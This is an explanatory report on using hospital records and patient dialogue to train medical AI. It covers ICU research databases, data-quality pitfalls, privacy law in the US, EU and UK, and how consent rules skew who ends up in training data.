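# Using hospital records and patient dialogue to train medical AI: data quality, privacy and consent

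## Hospital records and patient conversations as training data

Medical AI is software that learns from data about past patients to predict, summarise or advise on the care of new ones. Most of this data comes from the electronic health record (EHR), a hospital's digital file of a patient's coded diagnoses, drugs, measurements and written notes. Some comes from conversations between patients and clinicians. Nearly 96% of hospitals in the United States kept electronic records by 2015, according to *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), which documents a large research database from Boston.

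Nurses chart for the next shift, and coders assign codes so that the hospital gets paid. Training a model on these records is therefore a secondary use, meaning a use other than the care of the patient the record describes. The original purposes affect the data throughout, which is easiest to see by following one patient.

### One stay in intensive care

A 67-year-old woman with severe pneumonia might arrive at the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital that is the source of the MIMIC-IV dataset, and spend five days in its intensive care unit (ICU), partly on a ventilator. Two computer systems would hold her data. The hospital-wide record would store her laboratory results, orders and billing, while a separate program called MetaVision would store the bedside charting from the ICU.

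A bedside monitor measures heart rate continuously, but hospitals differ in how many of the readings they keep in the record. In *Salzburg Intensive Care database (SICdb)*, Sadeghi, Hempel and colleagues (2024) compared the Boston data with data from a hospital in Salzburg, Austria. They found an average of 1.09 heart-rate readings an hour in Boston and 56.8 in Salzburg. In Salzburg a machine records the heart rate about once a minute, while the Boston average is roughly what one would expect if staff filled in a chart every hour.

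When a hospital team puts a patient on a ventilator, someone types an entry into the record. The MIMIC-IV database attaches a staff code to that entry, but the code identifies the person who documented the ventilation, who may not be the person who started it. The recorded time is also approximate. *The Connected Intensive Care Unit Patient* (Essay, Shahin and colleagues, 2019) describes the same timing problem in eICU, a database from 208 American hospitals. Staff enter the insertion of a breathing tube by hand, so a researcher cannot tell whether a patient's circulation failed before or after the procedure.

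A laboratory result, such as a blood lactate, is in the record because a doctor ordered the test, so its mere presence often reflects that the doctor suspected a problem. Some tests are routine, however. In Salzburg, results cluster in the first hour after admission and again at about ten and sixteen hours, which Sadeghi and colleagues interpret as scheduled monitoring.

When a doctor prescribes a patient an antibiotic, the hospital's records include the doctor's order, the pharmacy's record, and a row for each dose a nurse gives. Only the dose rows are evidence that the patient received the drug. The admission and discharge times are also administrative entries. In one release of MIMIC-IV, some 713,000 rows of drug administration, about 2.5% of the total, fell outside those times.

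Hospital staff write the notes in a patient's record for each other. Nurses update the patient's list of problems mostly at the 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. shift changes, and a doctor writes a discharge summary at the end of the stay for whoever treats the patient next. The MIMIC collection contains 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients, according to Brown University's guide. The records include only the parts of patients' and families' conversations with doctors that somebody wrote down.

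Coders assign the billing codes last, after the patient has gone home. They read her file and choose the diagnosis and procedure codes that the hospital uses to prepare its bill. MIT, whose researchers build the database, lists these as "billed diagnoses". The code for pneumonia was not yet in her record while she was ill, so a model that receives it as an input for her first day in the unit is learning from information that no doctor at the bedside had.

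### Three ways to train on such a stay

The oldest use of these records is to train a predictor on tables. Each patient becomes a row of numbers, such as age, latest lactate and highest heart rate of the first day, with a label giving the recorded outcome the model should predict. Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, over thousands of rows until its outputs come close to the labels. For example, *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning*, published in August 2026, used ICU records from the United States, Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands to predict which patients would come off the ventilator successfully.

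Labels taken from hospital records are often less reliable than they seem. A hospital records deaths on its own wards but only some of those that happen elsewhere, so the label "died within a year of leaving hospital" can miss deaths. When the MIMIC team added state death records in 2022, the number of ICU patients with a date of death rose from 8,223 to 23,844. Until then, the data used to train a model on that label would have counted more than 15,000 dead patients as survivors.

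Researchers usually judge a predictor by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose that two patients out of five died. The model had given those two risks of 0.80 and 0.40, and had given the three survivors 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Pairing each death with each survivor makes 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. The patient at 0.80 ranks above all three survivors and the patient at 0.40 above two of them, so the model has five pairs in the right order:

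AUROC = 5 / 6 ≈ 0.83

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so dividing all five by ten leaves it at 0.83, even though one patient's predicted risk of death falls from 80% to 8%.

*Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (Khaled, Sabir and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 benchmark on MIMIC-IV in which a neural network designed to handle missing values scored 0.88, against 0.81 for simpler models. This means it ordered seven more pairs correctly in every hundred. Such a score means little unless the model is tested on patients whose records were not used in training. In November 2022, the MIMIC team removed 15,748 patients from the public release to keep as a test set.

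A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The first stage, pretraining, needs no separate labels. Developers write out each hospital stay as a chronological sequence of events (admission, high lactate, antibiotic, ventilator) and train the model to predict each event from the ones before it, so the record itself provides the answers. A team can then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples for one particular task. Khaled and colleagues report that this kind of pretraining has started to help on tasks with few labelled patients. Because many of the events are actions by staff, the model learns the hospital's habits as well as the course of the disease.

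The third use is fine-tuning a language model that has already learned from general text. The training data are pairs of input and desired output, such as the notes from a hospital stay and the discharge summary a doctor wrote from them. An ambient scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, has to be trained on transcripts paired with notes. Hospital files normally contain the note but not the conversation, so developers of dialogue systems use separate collections of recorded, online or acted consultations.

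### The open intensive-care databases

A team with no hospital of its own can apply to use an intensive-care database, which is a research copy of ICU patients' records. A large part of the field relies on these databases. In *Blood biomarker trajectories in ICU-directed prediction models*, Von Rekowski, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) examined 47 studies that followed ICU patients' blood tests over time and found 13 instances where models were developed on MIMIC or eICU, two of these databases.

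Researchers have both clinical and practical reasons to use records from intensive care rather than, say, general practice. In the talk *AmsterdamUMCdb*, Elbers (2026), the intensivist who presents the Dutch database, calls the ICU a "natural habitat" for machine learning because it produces a great deal of data, many patients die, diagnosis and prognosis are uncertain, and decisions have consequences. ICU data are also easier to export because much of the record sits in one bedside system. The Boston, Amsterdam and Salzburg teams all exported theirs from MetaVision.

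These reasons explain why ICU data suit a model, but the history of one laboratory better explains why the data were shared. In the 1970s Roger Mark's group at MIT needed heart recordings to develop arrhythmia detectors. *Making Big Data Useful for Health Care*, an account of a conference at MIT, reports that researchers then kept their databases to themselves, but Mark's team chose to share its own. According to Clifford (2026), in *From PhysioNet to foundation models*, the database held 48 half-hour recordings with about 109,000 labelled heartbeats, went out on magnetic tape from 1980 to around 100 sites, and became a standard for US regulatory approval of devices. The American Heart Association built a comparable database in the same years but never opened it to the public, and Clifford judges that it never had the same impact. Mark's group helped to found PhysioNet, the online repository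 for medical data, in 1999. The same laboratory produced the MIMIC series, whose 2011 release was the first public ICU database from a single hospital.

European hospitals followed, including ones in Bern and Salzburg. *HiRID, a high time-resolution ICU dataset* (Faltys, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) describes the Bern database, and *Salzburg Intensive Care database (SICdb), a freely accessible intensive care database* (Rodemund, Kokoefer and colleagues, 2024) describes the one in Salzburg.

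| Database and release | Place and years | Patients | Contents | Access | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III 1.4 | Boston, 2001–2012 | Over 40,000 | Roughly hourly vital signs, laboratory results, drugs, notes, imaging reports | PhysioNet credentials, training course, signed agreement | Khaled and colleagues |
| MIMIC-IV 3.1 | Boston, 2008–2022 | 364,627, of whom 65,366 had an ICU stay | ICU charting, laboratory results, orders, drugs, billing codes; notes and chest X-rays in linked sets | As for MIMIC-III | Johnson and colleagues |
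| eICU 2.0 | 208 US hospitals, 2014–2015 | 139,367 | Vital signs, laboratory results, nurse charting, treatments, severity scores | As for MIMIC-III | Essay and colleagues |
| AmsterdamUMCdb 2026.01 | Amsterdam, 2003–2023 | About 65,000 | Vital signs, laboratory results, drugs; free text only a possibility for later | Training and a licence agreement that a practising intensivist must sign | Elbers |
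| HiRID 1.1.1 | Bern, 2008–2016 | No count; almost 34,000 admissions | 681 variables, most monitor readings every two minutes; no free text | PhysioNet credentials, and the database's contributors review each study | Faltys and colleagues |
| SICdb 1.0.8 | Salzburg, 2013–2021 | 21,583 in release 1.0.6; over 27,350 admissions | Vital signs every minute, laboratory results, drugs; no notes | As for HiRID | Rodemund and colleagues, Sadeghi and colleagues |

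The Amsterdam figures come from a staged release whose final version is due in 2026. Most published work uses an older version, which has about 23,000 admissions. Access can also be slower than applicants would expect from the rules, since PhysioNet (2026) has warned them of significant delays after staff changes.

MIMIC-IV has the most patients of the six databases, but 141,175 of them passed through the emergency department and never entered a ward. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV draw on the same hospital and overlap from 2008 to 2012, so a model trained on one and tested on the other may be tested on patients it was trained on. The Bern database gives every admission a new patient number, so a researcher who divides it into a training set and a test set can easily put one person in both. Readmission is common enough for this to matter. In Salzburg, 3,986 of the 21,583 patients (18%) were admitted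 more than once. The choice is narrower for language models, because only the two MIMIC databases contain full-length clinical notes, and both come from the same hospital.

In their systematic review *Sharing is caring*, Jagesar, Dam and colleagues (2025) found seven public databases of adult ICU patients, including one from Northwestern in the United States and one from Zigong in China. In May 2026, Steil, Brandão Lima Vanhoz and colleagues (2026) added another, described in *Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care Brazil (MIMIC-BR)*, with 30,599 Brazilian patients who each had at least one ICU admission. Its table of deaths in hospital has 46 rows, equivalent to 0.15% of patients. Sadeghi and colleagues put ICU mortality at 5.2% in Salzburg and 7.7% in Boston, so the much lower Brazilian figure looks more like missing entries than better care. Researchers should check whether deaths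 are missing before using the Brazilian data to predict death.

### De-identified, pseudonymised and anonymous data

The teams behind these databases all removed identifying details, but they describe the result in different words, and the words have different legal effects.

Data are de-identified when someone removes or alters the details that point to a person, to the standard that a law or institution sets. Pseudonymised data carry a code in place of the name, and someone may still hold the key that links the two. Anonymous data cannot reasonably be linked to a person, so they fall outside European data protection law.

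In the United States, the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, treats data as de-identified if 18 types of identifier have been removed or if an expert finds that the risk of re-identification, the linking of a record back to its patient, is very small. Data that meet this standard can still count as personal data in Europe. Even specialists can confuse anonymised data with pseudonymised data. Rodemund and colleagues write that the Salzburg data are anonymised as defined in Article 4(5) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but that article defines pseudonymisation, and the regulation still applies to pseudonymised data. The Amsterdam team has a firmer basis for calling its data anonymous, because a privacy audit found that they were anonymous under the GDPR. Elbers describes a scale from identifiable to anonymous, on which data become anonymous once re-identification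 is no longer reasonably likely.

### From hospital file to released model

The order of work varies between projects, but most pass through the following steps, each with its own constraint.

1. Clinicians name the problem and the outcome to predict. This fixes the label, and with it much of what can go wrong later.
2. The hospital finds a legal basis for secondary use, and an ethics board decides whether patients must consent. The Bern, Salzburg and Brazilian projects all obtained a waiver of individual consent.
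3. Engineers extract the data. In Boston they drew up a master list of patients and kept only the rows that belonged to someone on it. Whoever is absent from the list is absent from every model that follows.
4. They reorganise the tables, sometimes into a shared format such as OMOP, which standardises the structure and coding of the data across hospitals. The new Amsterdam release and the Brazilian database both use it.
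5. They remove names and numbers, shift the dates, and remove or filter the free text.
6. Users check the data for errors, gaps and unequal care. Johnson and colleagues deliberately did no cleaning, so that the data would reflect real practice, and implausible values pass straight to the user.
7. The developers train or fine-tune the model, then test it on patients it has not seen, preferably from other hospitals (external validation).
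8. They test whether the model reveals anything about the patients in its training data, and decide who may have it. The MIMIC team asks users to treat any model derived from its data as sensitive and to share it only under the agreement that covers the data themselves.
9. A hospital tries the model on live patients and measures whether care improves.

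## Legal permission to reuse patient data

A hospital that wants to give a company 100,000 discharge notes to train a language model first needs a legal ground for this new use, because doctors wrote the notes for patient care. The notes would describe about 44,000 people, assuming the same ratio as the MIMIC collection, which has about 2.3 discharge summaries per patient. The available legal grounds differ between the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom.

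### The United States

HIPAA protects identifiable health information held by hospitals, insurers and their contractors. A hospital does not need patients' permission to use this information for treatment, payment or its own operations, which include improving the quality of its care, so it could train a model for its own wards. Helping a company develop a product is a different purpose, and the hospital has four legal options for doing so.

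The most direct form of permission is the patient's authorisation, a signed form that describes the information, names who will disclose and receive it, states the purpose and gives an expiry date (for research, the form can state that there is none). Patients can revoke it later, but this does not affect uses already made in reliance on it. Few hospitals would try to collect 44,000 signatures for old notes, when many of the patients have moved or died. Authorisation is more realistic for new data, because staff can ask patients at the visit.

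A hospital that cannot ask every patient for permission can apply for a waiver from an ethics board (in the United States, an institutional review board). The board must find that the project poses no more than minimal risk to privacy, and that the researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver or without the protected data. To show minimal risk, the researchers need a plan to protect patient identifiers and destroy them as early as possible, and they must promise in writing not to reuse the data. The waiver is only for research, which HIPAA defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company has a stronger case for meeting this definition if it will publish a study of its model than if it will only sell the model.

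Under HIPAA, a hospital can share a limited data set without a review board's approval. The hospital must remove names, street addresses, telephone numbers, medical record numbers and other direct identifiers, but it may keep dates, towns, postcodes and ages. Dates are valuable for training because a model of a hospital stay has to learn the order and timing of events. The recipient must sign a data use agreement, promising not to identify or contact patients and to hold its subcontractors to the same terms. The data may be used only for research, public health or health care operations, and they are still protected health information. Names in discharge notes are scattered through the text, so someone has to find and remove them before the notes can be shared this way.

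Payment complicates both the waiver and the limited data set. A hospital that receives something of value in exchange for protected information is selling it, which requires each patient's authorisation. The exception for research covers only a reasonable fee for preparing and sending the data. In *Dinerstein v. Google*, a former patient sued after the University of Chicago's medical center gave Google records containing dates and free-text notes, and received a licence to use the resulting models. The trial judge accepted in 2020 that such a licence could count as payment, but dismissed the case because the patient had not shown recoverable damages. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2023, finding no injury because nothing suggested that Google had tried to identify him.

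The fourth route is de-identification, after which HIPAA no longer applies. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, note that a hospital that removes the 18 identifiers listed in HIPAA, rather than relying on an expert, must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify someone. The hospital may then sell the notes at any price, and the buyer may resell them. In Stanford HAI's *De-Identifying Medical Patient Data Doesn't Protect Our Privacy* (2021), the Stanford professor of medicine Nigam Shah objected to this market, which was already worth billions of dollars and unknown to most patients. California and a few other states have banned re-identification, and hospitals usually make recipients promise not to attempt it. The Stanford article also wrongly implies that research on American records always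 requires de-identification, when the other three routes allow the use of data that still identify people.

A firm that transcribes dictation or runs an ambient scribe for a hospital already holds the hospital's notes. HIPAA calls such a firm a "business associate", meaning a contractor that handles protected information on the hospital's behalf. The firm may use the records only as its contract allows and, with narrow exceptions, only in ways the hospital itself could. One exception covers the firm's own management and administration. Another lets it pool data from several client hospitals to analyse those hospitals' operations. Training a model for sale to others is hard to justify under either. However, if the contract allows the firm to de-identify the records, the firm may then use the de-identified data in its own products. A hospital with this clause in its software contracts may be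 supplying training data without having separately decided to.

An American hospital would probably de-identify the 100,000 notes, because it would then need no signatures from patients and could charge any price. It would have to remove most dates and places from the text unless an expert certified that some could stay. After the transfer, little besides the contract would limit what the company could do with the notes.

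### The European Union

Under the GDPR, a hospital needs two legal grounds to reuse patient data. Article 6 requires a lawful basis for any use of personal data, such as consent, a public task, or a legitimate interest that the patient's own interests do not override. Article 9 also forbids processing health data unless an exception applies, and the two most relevant exceptions are explicit consent and scientific research. The research exception needs a basis in EU or national law, so the rules vary by country. Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024, for example, lets a hospital reuse its own treatment records for research without consent, but generally forbids sharing them with third parties. An ethics board's waiver does not by itself provide either ground.

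The GDPR also relaxes its limits on reusing data when the purpose is research. Normally a hospital may reuse data only for purposes compatible with the one they were collected for, but Article 5 treats research as compatible if safeguards such as pseudonymisation are in place. A recital extends "scientific research" to privately funded work and technological development. It is arguable whether training a commercial product qualifies, and a company with no research question would have a weak case.

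The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, so it applies to a company's use of coded patient notes only if the notes are still personal data once the company has them. The EU's Court of Justice considered this question in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed bank, and sent some to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name. Only the agency could link the codes to people. The court ruled that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. It depends on whether the recipient has means that it is reasonably likely to use to identify the person. The court also ruled that the agency should have told people about Deloitte when it collected their comments, because that duty depends on whether the agency could identify them, regardless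 of whether Deloitte could.

The coded notes therefore remain personal data for the hospital, and it has to consider what it told patients about who would receive their data. Whether the data are also personal data for the company depends on what they contain. A table of coded laboratory values might be anonymous to the company, but a discharge note that describes a rare operation after a widely reported accident could let a reader identify the patient without the key to the codes.

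In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model itself, or obtain such data by querying it, deliberately or not. Regulators are to decide case by case, using the developer's documentation and tests. The Board set no numerical threshold. The opinion does not cover the special rules on health data or whether a new use of data is compatible with the purpose for which it was collected, which are two of the main difficulties for hospitals.

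### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space regulation, which entered into force in March 2025, will create another route. Its rules on secondary use apply to most kinds of data, including electronic health records, from 26 March 2029, and to others, such as genetic data, from March 2031. A company will then apply for a permit from a public "health data access body". Permitted purposes include training and testing algorithms for medical devices and AI systems, while prohibited ones include advertising and decisions about a person's insurance. Once the body grants the permit, the hospital must supply the data.

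The company will work on the notes inside a secure processing environment rather than receive them as files. This is a controlled computer system from which users may download only non-personal data. The body provides anonymised data by default, or pseudonymised data if the applicant shows that the work requires it. A developer would want to take the trained model out of the environment. Whether it can do so should depend on whether the model counts as anonymous, so Opinion 28/2024 is likely to matter here too.

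Patients will be able to opt out at any time without giving a reason, and to reverse that decision later. An opt-out applies only to permits issued afterwards, so developers already training a model under an earlier permit could continue to use the person's notes. For certain public-interest purposes, countries may also let public bodies obtain the data of people who have opted out.

### Article 10 of the AI Act

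Lawfully obtained notes may still be unsuitable for training a medical device. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current wording of the EU AI Act's data requirements for high-risk AI systems. Training, validation and test data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". They must also reflect the place and setting where the system will be used, so a model for Austrian wards would be hard to defend if it were trained only on Boston data. Developers have to examine the data for gaps and for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination. Their data governance must also cover any assumptions about what the data measure and the original purpose of collection, which for discharge notes was to inform the doctor's colleagues.

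According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, most medical devices that use AI are high-risk, because device law already requires an outside body to assess them. A tool that only improved the wording of discharge letters might not be a medical device. The requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), one of two sets of amendments called the digital omnibus, postponed them for medical devices to 2 August 2028. The amending law, published on 24 July 2026 according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), also requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where device law already protects patients to the same standard as the AI Act. The Commission may limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases. Taylor Wessing also describes a December 2025 proposal to handle most AI requirements within device law, so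 it is uncertain how far Article 10 will eventually apply in medicine.

An amendment, the new Article 4a, already lets developers and users of AI systems process special categories of data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, such as unequal performance. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must then protect the sensitive data with measures such as pseudonymisation, keep them from other parties, and delete them once the bias is corrected.

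The second omnibus package, which is not yet law, would amend the GDPR itself. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that data would not be personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the individual. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states refused. They added wording on pseudonymisation instead. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council's first draft dropped the Commission's proposed definition of scientific research, which could have settled whether commercial training qualifies.

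The member states kept provisions on AI training in the Council's position. The privacy campaign group noyb, in *AI*, objects that this text would presume a company's legitimate interest in using personal data for AI. For hospital notes, that presumption would supply only the legal ground required by Article 6 of the GDPR, and health data also need an exception under Article 9. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains that the Commission proposed such an exception for sensitive data that end up in AI training sets. White reports that the Council's position also allows sensitive data in training, with new safeguards. Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament has a position, and its work paused after a split in its largest group, the EPP, according to the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, in *Digital Omnibus*. For now, hospitals must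 follow the existing GDPR.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the structure of the GDPR after it left the EU, so a hospital there needs the same two grounds. It must also respect the common-law duty of confidentiality, which covers what patients disclose during their care. Doctors may share this information with the patient's consent, under a statute, or where an overriding public interest justifies it. They can rely on implied consent to share it for the patient's own care, but not to train a company's model. In 2017 the Information Commissioner found that the Royal Free hospital in London had broken data protection law when it gave Google DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an alert for kidney injury, a use the patients would not have expected.

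Section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, which covers England and Wales, is the statutory exception to the duty of confidentiality. It allows the Health Research Authority, advised by its Confidentiality Advisory Group, to set the duty aside for medical research if seeking consent is impracticable and anonymous data would not be enough. The approval lifts only this duty, and data protection law still applies.

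Before using confidential patient information for research or planning, a hospital in England must normally remove the records of everyone who has registered a national data opt-out. The opt-out, available since 2018, does not apply to anonymous data or to projects the patient has specifically agreed to.

An English hospital could therefore anonymise the 100,000 notes and give them to the company without seeking section 251 approval or applying the opt-out. The Court of Appeal supported this approach in *Source Informatics* (1999), holding that pharmacists did not breach confidence by passing on anonymised prescription data for payment. But free text is hard to anonymise to the legal standard. If the company needed fuller notes, the hospital would have to seek section 251 approval and explain why anonymous notes would not be enough. Data protection law may also apply to the model. According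 to CMS's *When AI forgets to forget* (2026), training and using a model counts as processing personal data under the UK GDPR if people can reasonably be identified from the model or its output.

### Use without permission at Weill Cornell

Staff can also bypass all of these routes by pasting records into an AI tool. On 5 November 2026, Weill Cornell Medicine, a medical school in New York, announced that unnamed people had entered patients' radiology information into AI tools for research, without the patients' permission and against the school's privacy policies. Stempniak (2026) reports in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* that the school learned of this on 6 September. The data included diagnoses, treatment plans, dates and medical record numbers, but no names, addresses or Social Security numbers.

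The data contained no names, but it was not de-identified because it included medical record numbers. A hospital must remove these under HIPAA's list method, and even a limited data set cannot contain them. Weill Cornell found no evidence of misuse or of access by unauthorised people. It suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted and gave staff more training. Two weeks earlier, Johns Hopkins had alerted 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026).

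### What the law leaves open about trained models

Data protection law mostly regulates who may collect, see and share records. Tonekaboni and colleagues, who are computer scientists and legal scholars, argue that this leaves a gap, because a model can reveal details about patients in its training data even when everyone has handled the records correctly. In one of their scenarios, a vendor fine-tunes a note-writing tool on discharge summaries that still contain identifiers. A doctor accepts the tool's suggested ending to a sentence about a cardiology appointment, and another patient's name goes into the chart.

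American law is unclear about models trained on de-identified notes. The list method requires that the hospital have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. A test showing that the model reproduces patient information might give the hospital that knowledge, but Tonekaboni and colleagues consider the law uncertain on this point. In the EU, a model's output can be personal data even if it contains no name, and a hospital that deploys the model remains responsible for preventing disclosures even if a vendor fine-tuned it. The AI Act sets no threshold for memorisation (the model's retention of details of particular patients) or for membership inference (working out from a model whether a given person's data helped to train it).

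The gap seems narrower in Europe than in the United States, because Opinion 28/2024 makes a model's anonymity depend on whether personal data can be extracted from it or obtained by querying it. But a developer cannot know in advance what test result a regulator would accept as "insignificant". The scenarios are also illustrations rather than recorded incidents, and Tonekaboni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured well how common or serious such leakage is.

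In another of their scenarios, which involves no leak, patients agree to let their data be used for medical research, and years later the hospital contributes the records to a foundation model that other companies use commercially. Some patients then withdraw their consent, but their data have already influenced the model's parameters and are difficult to remove. The GDPR gives people a right to erasure in some circumstances, and the AI Act requires documentation of the training data, but neither settles what the developer must do to the model.

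A hospital can address some of these problems in its contract with the company. Before handing over the 100,000 notes, it could require the company to test the model for memorised text, keep the model's parameters off public download sites, report any leak, and agree in advance what happens to the model if patients withdraw. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that such terms add to the parties' legal duties but cannot replace them.

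## Whether patients should be asked first

The hospital with 100,000 discharge notes could lawfully release them in several ways without asking any of the 44,000 patients. Whether it should ask is an ethical question, but asking also affects data quality, because how a hospital asks influences which patients end up in the training set.

### Four approaches to permission

Under specific consent, a patient agrees to one named project after learning who will use her data, which parts of her record they want and why. She can refuse one project and accept the next, but the hospital has to ask again for every new model. This works poorly for foundation models, because their developers cannot list the eventual tasks in advance. Fewer people may also agree to specific requests than to broad ones. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies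 of the reuse of health records. Where people had to agree actively, an average of 79.2% accepted specific requests and 90.1% accepted broad ones, though these averages come from different studies of different populations.

Broad consent is a single agreement to future research described only in general terms. It differs from blanket consent, which has no limits. According to *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts*, a broad consent form may exclude commercial use or genetic studies, and it usually keeps ethics review and the right to withdraw. The consent can last up to 30 years in Europe, so patients may be agreeing to techniques that don't exist yet. It also leaves out patients who are unable to consent. *Broad consent in the emergency department* reports that only 48.6% of the 1,138 patients approached in four German emergency departments were capable of consenting,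 and that language was a leading obstacle.

With an opt-out, the hospital uses the records of everyone who does not object. Patients are told about this in a leaflet, on a website or by letter, and they usually cannot refuse one study without refusing all research. The dataset loses few people, sometimes because few know they can refuse. Radboud university hospital in the Netherlands relied on an opt-out until 2020. An internal check there found that about nine in ten patients did not know their data could be used for purposes other than their care (Lutomski and Manders, 2024, *From opt-out to opt-in consent for secondary use of medical data*).

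The last approach is to use records without asking. Patients may see a general privacy notice, but they cannot refuse. For example, ethics boards waived consent for MIMIC-IV because its data are de-identified, according to *Generative Foundation Model for Structured and Unstructured Electronic Health Records* (2025), which used the database. With this approach, no patients are missing from the data because they refused, but de-identification removes some detail, and a public objection can stop the whole project.

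### Who agrees and who does not

An Australian experiment in the review by de Man and colleagues gives the clearest evidence of how much the default affects participation. Researchers who wanted to link children's vaccination and hospital records randomly assigned 1,129 mothers to receive one of two letters. The study included 21% of the mothers who had to reply to take part and 95.6% of those who had to reply to stay out, since 4.4% of the second group opted out. The two groups had similar backgrounds, so the gap comes almost entirely from people who did not reply.

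The review's average agreement rate for opt-in studies is much higher, at 84%, but individual studies range from 18.6% to 99%, and two large American studies account for two-thirds of the people. The rate seems to depend a lot on how staff ask. It was 56.5% for requests by post, 85.5% for spoken requests, and 90.3% for requests during registration or intake.

When Radboud switched to opt-in, it asked 101,437 new patients over three and a half years. Of these, 65.3% agreed, 7.9% refused and 26.8% did not answer. Early on, staff tried to telephone 700 patients who had not answered. Of these, 316 agreed and 47 refused, and staff could not reach most of the others. Among those who gave an answer by phone, 87% agreed. Many had missed the original question or thought they had already answered it.

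The people who agree also differ from those who do not. In the Australian opt-in group, mothers with a university education were 3.4 times as likely to take part as those with the least schooling. In the opt-out group, participation did not differ significantly by education or income.

Illness can make patients more or less likely to consent. In a New Zealand study in the same review, 962 of 9,244 patients with invasive breast cancer did not consent to join a registry. The cancer had spread in 13% of the patients who did not consent and in 3% of those who did. By these figures, a dataset of consenting patients would lack a tenth of all patients but a third of those whose cancer had spread. Some of those who did not consent may never have received the form.

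In a German general practice, by contrast, the patients who consented were sicker. *Health disparities and selection bias in obtaining broad consent* (Brütting, Moser and colleagues, 2025) compared 439 patients who gave broad consent with 4,595 others. Of those who consented, 76.1% had a chronic illness, compared with 51.6% of the others. The consenting patients also had more contacts with a doctor in the year (15.0, compared with 9.2). Staff asked people who came in for appointments, so frequent visitors had more chances to consent. Nobody recorded how many declined. Developers therefore cannot correct for consent bias by assuming that volunteers are always healthier, or always sicker, than other patients.

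### How uneven refusal changes a dataset

The Radboud figures allow a comparison of opt-in and opt-out for the same patients. Under opt-in, the dataset contains everyone who said yes. Under opt-out, it would also include the patients who did not respond, assuming that they would not have objected and that the same people would refuse under either rule.

| | All patients asked | Opt-in | Opt-out |
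|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the Netherlands | 75,219 | 55,318 | 69,089 |
| Born in Turkey, Morocco or Syria | 1,650 | 759 | 1,337 |
| Second group as a share of the two | 2.15% | 1.35% | 1.90% |
| Aged 80 or over, as a share of all patients | 3.93% | 3.26% | 4.02% |

Opt-in reduces the share of patients in the data who were born in Turkey, Morocco or Syria by 37%, and opt-out reduces it by 12%. Nonresponse explains most of the difference, since 578 of these patients did not answer and 313 refused. The oldest patients seldom refuse but often do not answer, so their share falls under opt-in and rises slightly under opt-out.

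A developer could try to correct the opt-in dataset by weighting. Each of the 759 patients would count 1,650 / 759 ≈ 2.17 times and each Dutch-born patient 75,219 / 55,318 ≈ 1.36 times, which restores the original proportions. But the 759 would then also represent the 891 people who are absent. If the patients who agreed speak better Dutch or are less ill than those who are absent, weighting gives that difference more influence on the model. Weighting also cannot help with the 17,915 patients whose country of birth the hospital did not know, 61% of whom never answered.

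### The argument for asking

To get treated, patients tell doctors things they would tell few other people. Ali (2026), a trainee GP, writes in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that patients trust doctors with their "most intimate stories". On this view, only the patient is entitled to let more people hear those stories, so a hospital that passes them to a developer wrongs the patient even if no one is harmed.

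A patient may object to a project's purpose even if nobody will ever recognise her in its data. Defenders of reuse argue that a de-identified record exposes nobody, but this answers only the worry about exposure. Patients seem to refuse more often when the subject is sensitive. At Radboud, 17% of patients in the fertility department refused, about twice the hospital's overall rate. They were asked about leftover tissue as well as records, so some may have been refusing only the use of their tissue.

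Secrecy can also erode the trust in a health service that research depends on. In May 2021 the British government announced a central database of GP records in England. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) found that 1.34 million people opted out that June, raising the share of registered patients who had opted out from 2.77% to 4.97%. More recently, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a minister told MPs opt-outs were being driven by mistrust of Palantir, the American firm that supplies an NHS data platform. Opt-outs had risen by about 60,000 in four months, or 0.1% of registered patients.

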